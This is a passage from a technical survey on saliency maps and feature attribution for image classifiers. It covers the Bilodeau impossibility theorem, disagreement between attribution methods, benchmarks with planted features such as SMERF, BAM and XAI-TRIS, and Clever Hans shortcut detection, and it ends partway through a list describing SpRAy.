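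Photographs can have a similar structure. A cat may appear anywhere in the frame, so a given pixel may have nearly the same range of colours in photographs of cats as in photographs of dogs. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the information about the label may lie entirely in the dependencies between pixels, and leave a definition for such cases to future work.

The group's benchmark doesn't apply the property literally. In its XOR task, every image contains a T-shaped and an L-shaped block, each either brighter or darker than the background. The label depends on whether the two blocks are both brighter or both darker, as opposed to one of each. Clark and colleagues count the pixels of both shapes as correct, although neither shape alone is associated with the label if all four combinations are equally common.

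Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, concede that looking at single features is not enough, and they propose a different criterion based on what causes what. Their main example is a blood glucose test for diabetes on a patient who has eaten breakfast:

$$\text{glucose} = 85 + 0.4 \times \text{carbohydrates} + 40 \times \text{diabetes} + \text{noise}$$

Apart from the noise, a reading of 125 fits either a healthy patient who has eaten 100 grams of carbohydrates or a diabetic patient who has eaten none. Under conditional Shapley values, a large breakfast therefore counts as evidence against diabetes, and a reader could easily mistake this for a health benefit.

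Martin and Haufe draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Breakfast and diabetes both have arrows pointing to glucose, and nothing else connects them. They are unrelated until someone looks at the glucose reading, which makes each of them an alternative explanation for it. The new method calculates what one would learn about diabetes from breakfast if someone had set the glucose level by hand. The answer is nothing, so breakfast scores zero. In XOR, by contrast, both features have arrows pointing directly to the label. When the label is 1, each scores 1/4, and together they account for its rise above the average of 1/2. (Martin and Haufe illustrate this point with $Y = X_1X_2$, but if the features take the values 0 and 1, each is associated with the label, since $Y$ can't be 1 when $X_1$ is 0.)

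The method gives $X_2$ a score of zero and $X_1$ a score of 1.75 in Example B, using the same averages and variances as before. These scores no longer add up to the output of 3, so they aren't shares of it.

The method also needs a causal graph, which usually takes expert knowledge to draw. Martin and Haufe point out that using such a graph means assuming that each variable means the same thing throughout the dataset, which is typically untrue of pixels. Even with a suitable graph, the scores would not depend on the particular network someone wants to explain, because they come from new models that the researchers fit to predict the true label. If one network recognised cats by their faces and another by a watermark, both would get the same map.

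## Important only relative to a stated question: the impossibility theorem and its lesson

The definitions so far score the same regions differently, and each has an example where its scores are the sensible ones. This suggests the question "Which pixels are important?" is incomplete. A loan applicant who wants a different decision, a developer checking for a watermark and a radiologist comparing two X-rays all want to know what is important, but they may need different maps.

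### When methods disagree

People who use attribution methods often see them conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them said that scores from different methods aren't directly comparable, so they looked at which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. The researchers turned these habits into six measures:

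| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Fraction of the top $k$ features that both methods share |
| Rank agreement | Fraction that both share and put in the same position |
| Sign agreement | Fraction that both share and give the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Fraction that both share, with the same position and sign |
| Rank correlation | Order of a chosen set of features (1 if identical, about 0 if unrelated) |
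| Pairwise rank agreement | Fraction of pairs in that set that both methods put in the same order |

On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP, a way of approximating Shapley values, was 0.8977. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Some of the gap may come from the size of the features, because LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions while the other two scored single pixels.

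The results for a network that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend are easier to interpret, because every method scored the same seven features. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the feature's value agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

The first pair measures how fast the output changes near the input, and the second measures shares of the output. These measures can rank features differently without either being wrong, even in a linear model. Suppose two features have weights of 3 and 1 and values of 0.1 and 2. The gradient ranks the first feature higher, by 3 to 1. With a baseline of zero, the first feature contributes 0.3 to the output and the second contributes 2, so the second ranks higher.

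The agreement within the second pair has a mathematical explanation. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider any method with completeness, linearity and the dummy property. For a smooth model, they show that its scores are

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x_i') + r_i$$

where $r_i$ is a remainder. If the method's scores also change only gradually as the model changes, the size of the remainder is at most $\tfrac12 LdM$. Here $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is the model's greatest curvature and $L$ measures how strongly the scores react to changes in the model. When the model is nearly linear, all such methods therefore give roughly the same scores.

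Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods also disagree because complex models make the true explanation harder for any method to find, so different methods go wrong in different ways. That may account for some of the disagreement, but it can't account for the linear example.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) conclude more generally, in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, that attribution methods can't all be formal versions of the same idea of importance, because they have diverged. By contrast, when mathematicians in the 1930s tried to define what can be computed, several very different definitions turned out to be equivalent, which was good evidence that they had captured a single idea.

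In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked people how they resolve disagreements between explanation methods. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that the methods agree more. This would spare people the choice, but methods that agree perfectly can still all be useless for the question at hand.

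### A question as a test

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this for a large family of methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They begin with a person who wants to know how the model's output would respond if one feature changed by up to some amount $\delta$, such as whether brightening a watermark pixel raises or lowers the predicted probability of disease.

They treat this as a hypothesis test. Let $\mathcal F_0$ be the set of models in which brightening the pixel raises the output, and $\mathcal F_1$ the set in which it lowers the output. The person doesn't know which set the model belongs to and sees only the scores $\phi(f)$. A rule $h$ turns the scores into a probability of answering "lowers". Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

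$$\text{Spec} = \min_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\big[1-h(\phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{Sens} = \min_{f\in\mathcal F_1} h(\phi(f))$$

Specificity is the chance of correctly answering "raises", and sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering "lowers". (This sensitivity is unrelated to the property of the same name that Integrated Gradients satisfies.) Both take the worst case over the models in the set. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "lowers" with probability $\tau$ has a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1-\tau$, so the two add up to 1 whatever the value of $\tau$.

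The theorem needs two assumptions:

1. The feature can take a range of values around its current one, and the baseline puts some weight on values outside the range that the person is asking about.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in either of the two ways inside the range and follow straight lines outside it.

A black baseline usually meets the first assumption, unless the pixel is already dark. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second, because networks built from ReLUs can reproduce any function made of straight pieces. The main theorem then says that for every complete and linear attribution method, and every rule for reading its scores,

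$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1$$

No rule can therefore guarantee better results than guessing.

### One pixel, three models

An example with a single pixel shows why. Suppose its brightness is 0.8, the baseline is black (0), and the person wants to know what happens between 0.7 and 0.9. Three models give these outputs, with straight lines in between:

| Model | Brightness 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Score |
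|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Falling | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Flat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(0.8) - f(0)$, which is 0.5 for all three models. If each model's output for a black pixel is raised from 0 to 0.5, and its outputs for pixel values between 0.7 and 0.9 stay the same, all three scores become 0. Raising the output for a black pixel to 1 would make them −0.5. Changing the model near the baseline can therefore produce any score without affecting the behaviour the person asked about.

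Real images have many pixels, and linearity lets the one-pixel construction work inside a model with any number of them. Bilodeau and colleagues use a version of linearity that applies to models that add up separate functions of each feature. It requires each feature to get the score it would get by itself.

The rest of the proof uses a rising model and a falling model with the same scores $\phi^*$. The rule must treat them alike, so its specificity is at most $1 - h(\phi^*)$ and its sensitivity is at most $h(\phi^*)$. Their sum is therefore at most 1.

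In this construction, all complete and linear methods give the feature the same score, so the theorem doesn't show that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, as Sarpong and Commey suggest. It also doesn't show that completeness and linearity conflict, since Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result with a similar name. It shows that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one largely duplicates another. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not require collinearity.

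### What the scores leave open

The theorem rules out two common inferences from complete and linear scores. A positive score doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, as the falling model shows. A score of zero doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature, because the rising and falling models both score zero when the output for a black pixel is 0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials that made the second inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

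The scores in the table are still correct as shares of the output. If the question is what would happen when the falling model's pixel turns black, the score of 0.5 is the right answer, since the output would drop from 0.5 to 0. The gradient of −2 would be misleading here because it suggests that darkening the pixel raises the output, which is true only down to a brightness of 0.7.

Because of the first assumption, the theorem doesn't apply when the baseline lies entirely within the range that the person cares about. For example, a developer could use a copy of the photograph as the baseline, with the watermark replaced by matching background. The scores of the watermark's pixels then add up to the change in output from removing it. This total answers the developer's question, though she could have found it just by running the network on both images and subtracting the outputs.

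### How much the worst case matters

Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures, so one unfavorable model in each set is enough to make a rule fail. A defender of Shapley values might reply that ordinary training never produces such models. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that extra knowledge about the model can help. With a linear model, for instance, dividing a score by $x_i - x_i'$ gives the exact slope. The formula from Taimeskhanov and Garreau extends this to nearly linear models, but its bound on the remainder grows with the number of features, so for an image with 10,000 pixels the formula guarantees little unless the curvature is tiny. Limiting how steep the model can be doesn't help either, because the construction still works under that limit.

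Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and they can succeed where complete methods fail. In the table, the gradients are 2, −2 and 0, regardless of the output for a black pixel. For any one differentiable model, the gradient correctly describes what happens within a small enough range, because it depends only on the model's behaviour at the image itself. How small the range must be depends on the model, and if the output ripples very rapidly, the range could be too small to be useful.

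*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method for language models and shows that the method's scores are neither complete nor linear in the sense Bilodeau and colleagues use. The scores only rank components against one another, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, but this doesn't prove that they are reliable. Showing that they answer a particular question still requires separate evidence.

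To see whether the problem also occurs outside the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues studied a family of one-feature models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They compared the sign of the score at $x = 1$ with the sign of the slope and found that the signs differ at least a quarter of the time.

With $n = 2$ and a baseline equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8, the score is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$, so the signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time. Their calculation, however, assumes that the baseline averages zero. With a single baseline of 0.8, the score is $0.36a - 0.2$ and the signs differ only about 2% of the time. The result shows that the models need not be contrived, but how often the sign misleads depends heavily on the baseline.

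### Eight datasets

Experiments with trained networks are better evidence about practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables of data, on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three were image collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They took 20 test examples from each dataset and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then checked whether the attribution scores could predict two things:

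- whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, which matters to someone seeking a different decision
- whether the output varied unusually much, which matters to someone looking for spurious features

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

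The first test was a little unfair to the complete methods because it treated a higher score as evidence that raising the feature would help. Even in a linear model, a feature below its baseline gets a score with the opposite sign to its slope. On the tabular data, one of the baselines for Integrated Gradients was each feature's average, so many values were below it. Another baseline, each feature's minimum, avoids this problem. It generally did better, which fits this explanation, but was still often close to guessing. The objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every possible rule for reading the scores.

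The image results also have a narrow scope. The experiments tested ten randomly chosen pixels at a time, each by itself, whereas people usually look at whole regions of a map. A map might be useless for predicting the effect of one pixel and still show roughly which part of the image matters. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments didn't test the methods on groups.

### Querying the model

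Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from what the person wants to know and running the model on enough altered inputs to answer that question. They apply this to spurious features. Suppose someone wants to know whether raising a pixel's brightness by up to $\delta$ ever changes the output by at least $\varepsilon$. She tries $n$ random settings in that range and concludes that the model uses the pixel if the output changes for any of them. She never draws this conclusion about a model that ignores the pixel, so the specificity is 1.

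For the sensitivity, she needs a limit on how steep the model can be. Let $L$ be the most that the output can change per unit of brightness. If some setting changes the output by $\varepsilon$, every setting closer than $\varepsilon/L$ to it must change the output at least slightly. These settings form a window of width $2\varepsilon/L$, so according to Bilodeau and colleagues

$$\text{Sens} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

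With $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, each query has a 40% chance of landing in the window, and there is a 92% chance that at least one of five queries does. If the watermark covers ten pixels and any combination of changes might matter, the chance per query falls to $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 10,000. Reaching a sensitivity of 90% then takes about 22,000 queries.

Even this estimate is too optimistic for some models. If the output begins to change only near the top of the range, half of the window lies outside the range, and the chance for one pixel is 20% instead of 40%. The chance for ten pixels is then $0.2^{10}$, which raises the number of queries needed to more than 22 million.

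So many queries are needed mostly because the question is broad, covering every combination of small changes to ten pixels in any model of limited steepness. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, in the worst case, every way of querying the model requires a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A developer who only wants to know whether replacing the watermark with background changes the output needs one extra run of the network per photograph. She then knows exactly what she has measured, though she has to choose the replacement carefully because the network may react to it.

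### Stating the question

Bordt and colleagues want each explanation method to come with a specific question that it answers. Their example is counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction. Someone can want to know what that change is without having heard of the algorithm that computes it, so the question avoids the circularity that Haufe and colleagues criticise.

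Two recent proposals try to make the question behind a saliency map explicit. One of them, *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), classifies maps by the classes they compare. A map may explain why the network output "husky", why it output "husky" and not "shih-tzu", or why its output fell within a group of classes, such as dogs. Fur texture could be a good explanation of why the network output "husky" and not "shih-tzu", but a poor one of why it output "dog" and not "cat".

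For each kind of question, the researchers propose a score based on blacking out a map's highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of the image. For "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", they track the probability of "shih-tzu" minus the probability of "husky". If the map is good, this difference should rise as pixels are blacked out. They adapted ten combinations of method and network type to these questions and found that Iterated Integrated Attributions consistently did best. On the probability-difference test, using a standard network and ImageNet photographs, it scored 25.07, compared with 13.48 for Integrated Gradients. Three of the researchers had helped develop the winning method, so independent tests would be welcome.

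This classification determines which classes the map should compare, but not what kind of importance it should show. The scores all measure the effect of removing pixels, which is only one definition of importance. A person asking "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" might instead want to know which small changes would switch the model's answer to shih-tzu.

Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the choices behind a map's calculation and propose a ten-item checklist for doing so. They recommend that, before concluding that two methods disagree, researchers check that both explain the same output, score features of the same size, and use the same baseline and treatment of missing features, and then measure each method's approximation error. Only differences that remain count as real disagreements. By this standard, the near-zero correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad isn't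 a real disagreement, because the two methods compute different quantities.

Reporting these choices lets other people reproduce a map and compare it fairly with others, but it doesn't make the map relevant to what they want to know. For example, the theorem still applies to every score in a map reported as Integrated Gradients for the "disease" logit, computed pixel by pixel with a black baseline.

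A developer worried about the watermark could ask how far the probability of "cat" falls across these 200 cat photographs when matching background replaces the watermark. This question is complete because it specifies the output, the region and the comparison, so anyone who doubts the answer can repeat the measurement. But she can ask it only if she already suspects the watermark. If she doesn't, she can run the same measurement on every region in turn. This produces a removal map in which every score has a stated meaning, though like any removal map it can miss redundant features.

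## Does the correct map depend on how the model reasons? Tests with known reasoning

When a saliency map fails a localisation test, the map may be wrong or the network may be using something unexpected, and the test can't show which. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark called SMERF to remove that ambiguity. They choose a rule for labelling images, train a network to follow it, and check whether saliency maps mark the objects the rule uses.

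### Seven rules for one picture

The images, which Kim and colleagues call TextBox, are simplified versions of the baseball photograph. Each is 64 by 64 pixels and has white objects at random positions on a black background. The letter B stands for the bat, a 4-by-4 box for the hitter and a 10-by-10 box for the glove. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, each with its own bucket of images.

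The letter is the true feature and the boxes are the spurious ones. A network has no reliance on spurious features if it uses only the letter, and full reliance if it uses only the boxes. With conditional reliance, one object determines which other object the network consults. Kim and colleagues used seven rules:

| The label is 1 if | Reliance on the boxes | Correct map for an image with a B and both boxes |
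|---|---|---|
| The letter is B | None | Letter |
| The large box is present | Full | Large box |
| Both boxes are present | Full | Both boxes |
| With a small box: the large box is present. Without one: the letter is B | Conditional | Both boxes |
| With a large box: the small box is present. Without one: the letter is B | Conditional | Both boxes |
| With a small box: the letter is B. Without one: the large box is present | Conditional | Small box and letter |
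| With a large box: the letter is B. Without one: the small box is present | Conditional | Large box and letter |

All seven rules give the label 1 to an image with a B and both boxes, but together they have five different correct maps. Someone who knows only that the task is to find the B would expect the map to mark the letter, which is correct for one of the seven rules. The other six are bad ways to find a B, but if a network follows one of them, its map should show that.

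### Did the network learn the rule?

Kim and colleagues trained a network for each rule and tested it on new images from every bucket that the rule labels. Overall accuracy would not show whether a network had learned the rule. Suppose the rule requires both boxes, but the network detects only the large one. It makes mistakes only when the large box appears without the small one, which happens in three of the twelve buckets, so its accuracy would be zero in those buckets but still 75% overall. The actual networks were at least 90% accurate in every bucket, and 100% accurate for the two rules that involve a single object.

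Some buckets differ by only one object, so comparing them also works as a removal test. This test avoids the usual problem with filler pixels because the background really is black and the network was trained on images without the object.

To score the maps, Kim and colleagues rescale the pixel scores $a_i$ so that they add up to 1. If $P$ contains the pixels of the objects that the rule uses for that image, and $Q$ contains the pixels of the other objects, then

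$$\text{PAFL} = \sum_{i\in P} a_i, \qquad \text{SAFL} = \sum_{i\in Q} a_i$$

PAFL and SAFL stand for primary and secondary attribution focus level. A map succeeds if its PAFL is above 0.5 and fails if its SAFL is higher than its PAFL. If both are low, most of the map's total attribution is on the background.

These scores detect some errors that overlap (IoU) misses. In one of their examples, the map gives every pixel of the correct object a score of 1 and every pixel of a wrong object a score of 0.8. IoU rates this map as perfect because it keeps only as many top pixels as the correct object contains. The PAFL is 0.75 and the SAFL is 0.24.

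The focus scores don't adjust for size, however. In an image with both boxes and no letter, a map that gives every white pixel the same score contains no information about the network. Yet its PAFL is 100/116, or 0.86, if the network uses only the large box, and 0.14 if it uses only the small one.

### One object, then several

For the two single-object rules, all methods had an average PAFL above 0.5 except plain gradients, SmoothGrad and two modified forms of the gradient (DeconvNet and guided backpropagation). But even the better methods did worse as images contained more irrelevant objects, because some of the score shifted to those objects from the relevant one. Only a version of DeepLIFT succeeded in every bucket that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects.

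PAFL dropped for every method when the rules involved several objects. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which had been among the best methods, barely reached 0.5 on average. Only one version of relevance propagation succeeded in every bucket for any of these five rules, and it did so only on the both-boxes rule.

The averages also hide some very poor results. Under one conditional rule, the label depends on the small box if the large box is present, and on the letter otherwise. For an image with a B and a large box but no small box, the label is 0 and the map should mark the large box. Of 15 methods, 13 had their lowest PAFL for this rule on such images, and most of them gave more of the total to the letter.

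Some credit for the letter would be reasonable if importance means a share of the output. Treat each object as one region, with a black image as the baseline. The network outputs 0 for the large box alone, 1 for the B alone and 0 for both together. Training under this rule never included the empty image, so let its output be $u$, somewhere between 0 and 1. The Shapley values are

$$\phi_{\text{letter}} = \frac{1-u}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{large box}} = -\frac{1+u}{2}$$

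If $u$ is 0.5, the letter scores 0.25 and the box −0.75. The letter has a nonzero score because it would have changed the output if the box had been absent. But the box's score is at least as large in magnitude as the letter's for every value of $u$, so a map that gives the letter more importance than the box is hard to defend on either definition.

The same drop from simple to complex rules occurred with two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16. Adversarial training made gradients and SmoothGrad better at the single-object rules, but every method still did worse on the complex ones. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method scored far below 0.5 in its worst bucket, even for a single-object rule.

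### Every object highlighted

Kim and colleagues show maps from Integrated Gradients, which was one of the best methods on average, for four images under each of the rules. Essentially every object is bright in every map. In one image, the large box looks like the most important object under two rules that don't use it there.

Someone who didn't know the rule could not learn it from these maps. The maps highlight both the letter and the boxes, so they would seem to confirm a reader's guess that the network uses either one. They show the unexpected feature but don't distinguish it from features that don't affect the network's decision.

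If the baseline is black, black background pixels always score zero, which automatically produces part of this pattern. Only the white objects can have nonzero scores, and the reader has to judge which ones matter from their relative brightness in the map. Stadium pixels aren't black, so with that background the method loses the advantage of automatic zeros.

A black baseline doesn't explain why irrelevant objects score above zero, because Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel that never affects the output. The network's output must therefore respond to the irrelevant box somewhere along the path from the baseline. This is compatible with the bucket tests, which check the predicted label, because the box could raise a logit without changing that label. The path also passes through images with grey objects, which the network never saw in training and nobody tested.

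Some of these maps may therefore correctly show the quantity that Integrated Gradients measures but still misrepresent the rule. This is a fair defence of the method's mathematics, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know what the prediction depends on.

### Planting a feature in real photographs

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced BAM, a benchmark that pastes objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. One network was trained to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects lowered the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance level, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. A dog should therefore score higher in the object network's maps than in the scene network's. Among the saliency maps, Grad-CAM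 best distinguished the two networks.

In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted a picture of a dog until adding it to a scene barely changed a network's output. In over 80% of images, most methods still scored that part of the image much higher with the dog than without it. Grad-CAM and plain gradients were the exceptions.

BAM compares maps but doesn't determine what share of a map's total a planted feature should get. Planting a feature also doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues, in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), examined an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds against different backgrounds, which assumed that a correct map would mark only the background. They found that a network trained on those images could classify them by the animal alone or by the background alone. Even the background could reveal the animal,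 because cutting out a dog leaves a dog-shaped hole.

Their solution was to make the original contents of the photograph useless. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and kept each label with probability $r$, flipping it otherwise. A network that uses only the birds can then expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$ the labels are random, so nothing in the original photographs predicts them. Zhou and colleagues then altered every photograph whose new label was positive, for example by adding a watermark. A network that is right much more than half the time must be using the alteration. Their test sets had 200 photographs, so the chance of reaching 95% accuracy by luck is less than one in $10^{43}$.

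They trained 100 networks this way, using five kinds of alteration: a watermark, blurred edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of noise. About 70% of the networks were more than 95% accurate. For these, almost all of a map's total should be inside the altered region. No method consistently came close. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A map of random scores would average 40%, so SHAP partly found the feature, but nearly a third of its total was on parts of the photograph that carried no information about the label.

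Zhou and colleagues also varied how easy the alteration was to see. The watermark's lettering ranged from 7 to 15 pixels in size, and the noise affected between 2% and 10% of the pixels in its stripe. All versions of an alteration covered the same region. SHAP gave more of its total to the watermark's region as the lettering got bigger, and no other combination of method and alteration had a consistent trend. SHAP's trend is unhelpful because a map is more useful when the watermark is small. A person looking through the photographs would probably notice a large one without a map.

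Their tests with less random labels are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues calculated a minimum share for the altered region from Shapley values, using the accuracy one could expect from each part of the image. That accuracy is 0.5 with no information, 1 with the altered region, 1 with the whole image and at most $r$ with the rest of the photograph. The region's share of the total rise is therefore at least

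$$\frac{\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-r)\big]}{1-0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

With $r = 0.5$, the region should get all of the attribution. With $r = 1$, the labels are the original ones, and the region should still get at least half. But a network could then recognise the birds and ignore the watermark, and a faithful map would give the watermark no attribution. The formula credits the watermark because the watermark predicts the label, as conditional Shapley values would. Only the results with random labels clearly test whether a map reflects what the network uses.

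### When a missing object decides

Knowing the rule does not always determine the correct map. Suppose the label is 1 only if both boxes are present, and an image contains just the large one. The label is 0 because the small box is missing. SMERF lists no object that the map should focus on for this or any other image labeled 0 under this rule. PAFL therefore measures the maps only on images that contain both boxes.

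SMERF treats a similar case differently. Its conditional rule checks for the small box if the large box is present and otherwise reads the letter. For an image with a large box and an A, the label is again 0 because the small box is missing, but SMERF says the map should focus on the large box. Removing that box wouldn't change the label, because the rule would then read the A and output 0. SMERF probably marks the large box because its presence makes the rule check for the small box. But the both-boxes rule could also be written as "if the large box is present, check for the small box; otherwise, output 0." The large box would then deserve a mark under that rule too. So SMERF's ground truth depends partly on how someone phrases the rule, even though the phrasing doesn't change any label.

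In the simplest task of XAI-TRIS, a benchmark from Clark and colleagues, each image contains either a T shape near the top left or an L shape near the bottom right. The correct pixels include both places in every image, because an empty top left corner is "just as informative" as an L in the opposite corner. When Clark and colleagues place the shapes at random, they count only the pixels of the shape that is present as correct, because the missing shape no longer has a fixed position.

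Zhou and colleagues also count the whole region where an alteration could appear, whether or not a given photograph has it. They found that maps consistently detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network may output "negative" by default unless it detects a watermark. Methods such as LIME, which cover parts of the image, can also hide an existing watermark much more easily than they can create a missing one.

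*What is Missing?* (2026) points out that a concept whose absence counts as evidence for a class usually doesn't appear in images of that class, so maps of those images can't mark it. The paper proposes also computing maps for the class on images of other classes. In the both-boxes example, this means mapping the score for label 0 on an image that contains both boxes. Removing either box would raise that score, so both boxes should count against label 0. A user can do this without suspecting that the boxes matter, since the dataset already contains images with label 1. But such a map explains how the model scores the class in general, and the user still has to work out that a missing box decided the model's output for the original image.

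### Truth about the data or about the network

XAI-TRIS derives its correct pixels from the way the images were made, without checking which of them a network uses. In the T and L task, a network could look only at the top left corner and answer "L" if it is empty. It would always be right. For an image with an L, a map that marks the L would get full marks for placing all its importance on correct pixels, although this network ignores the L. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a model may use only some of the informative pixels. Their scores are lenient on maps that omit some of these pixels, but they don't detect when a map marks informative pixels the network doesn't use.

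*XAI-Units* (2025) therefore pairs synthetic data with handcrafted models, on the grounds that ground truth from data alone isn't trustworthy when different models can fit the same data. *ShapBPT* (2026) goes further in one of its experiments and replaces the network with a formula. If $G$ is the outline of an object and $S$ is the set of visible pixels, the model's output is

$$v(S) = \frac{|S\cap G|}{|G|}$$

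Every pixel in the outline adds the same amount and every other pixel adds nothing, so the correct map is known exactly. However, this test can't evaluate methods such as Grad-CAM, which need a network's internal layers.

Another approach is to measure an ordinary network's behaviour. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) builds on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds with interchangeable beaks, wings and other parts. Software can remove a wing and draw exactly what was behind it, and the training images include birds with missing parts. The true importance of a part is how much the network's output falls when that part is removed. This measurement doesn't assume that the network learned a particular rule, and it is valid even if the network often misclassifies the birds.

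Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the test to silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers, and found significant limitations in the nine methods they tried. But their ground truth is a removal score, so if either the beak or the tail is enough, as in Model B, a Shapley map that gives each half the credit counts as wrong. For tables, they lower a feature by one hundredth of its range instead of removing it, which is closer to measuring a gradient. A method that divides up the output relative to a baseline of zero can fail this test because it measures a different quantity, even if it measures that quantity correctly.

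### Which part of the letter?

Even SMERF's bucket tests establish only which objects matter, not which pixels within them. A network might tell A from B by the bottom of the letter alone, yet PAFL would give a perfect score to a map that highlighted only the top. The test from *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) has the same limitation. It places filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on busy *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds and treats the shapes as the network's decision regions, but a network could tell whether a circle is filled from its centre alone. These benchmarks can show that a map highlights the wrong object, but they can't confirm the fine detail that makes some maps look precise.

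Kim and colleagues answer the usual objection, that nobody needs explanations of boxes and letters, by arguing that their results are roughly an optimistic upper bound on how well a method would do in more complicated settings. The drop with stadium backgrounds supports this. Yang and Kim similarly argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. That seems reasonable for a method that is supposed to work on any network, since one clear failure refutes that claim. But such a failure doesn't tell us how often the method fails on chest X-rays, where the network, the images and the features are all different.

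Good results are weaker evidence, because a method may pass these tests just by finding conspicuous objects. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that planted structures that stand out, such as artificial lesions in medical scans, may inflate a method's score. In XAI-TRIS, a simple edge detector that did not use the network beat nearly all the attribution methods when the shapes could appear anywhere on a background of smooth noise.

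Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run on a problem close to the user's own before interpreting the real network. A developer trains other networks that must use a known feature, then checks whether the saliency method marks it. For chest X-rays, she could scramble the diagnoses, add a small tag to the films now labelled positive and train the same kind of network on them. The tag would then be the only clue to the label, whereas a real network would probably combine a tag with signs of disease. She could instead leave 90% of the diagnoses unchanged. A network with clearly more than 90% accuracy must then be using the tag for at least some patients, but she would no longer know what share of the map's total importance the tag should get.

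## Can a map alert someone to a feature they did not expect?

In the tests where the network's reasoning was known, researchers planted a feature and checked whether a map marked it. A developer looking at a new network's maps doesn't know which feature to check for. The network seems to work well, so something in the maps has to make her suspicious.

Saliency maps have alerted researchers to an unexpected feature at least once. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined maps from an image classifier that recognised horses and found that it was predicting "horse" from a photographer's copyright tag in the corner of the pictures. (The title refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.) Nobody had planted the tag as a test, so the case is good evidence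 that maps can reveal something their readers hadn't anticipated.

We can't tell from one success how often maps alert people to unexpected features, because researchers write about the shortcuts they find, and nobody can count the ones their maps didn't show.

### Sorting maps into groups

A developer who opens only a few maps could easily miss a tag that appears in only some of the horse photographs. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that the maps for the other photographs may look perfectly sensible, so she would have to examine a large number before concluding that the network has no bad habits. Lapuschkin and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the maps automatically. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis or SpRAy, has five steps:

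1. Compute a map for every image of interest, such as all the horses, using layer-wise relevance propagation, and shrink it.
2. Measure how similar each pair of maps is.
3. Turn the similarities into a short list of coordinates for each map.
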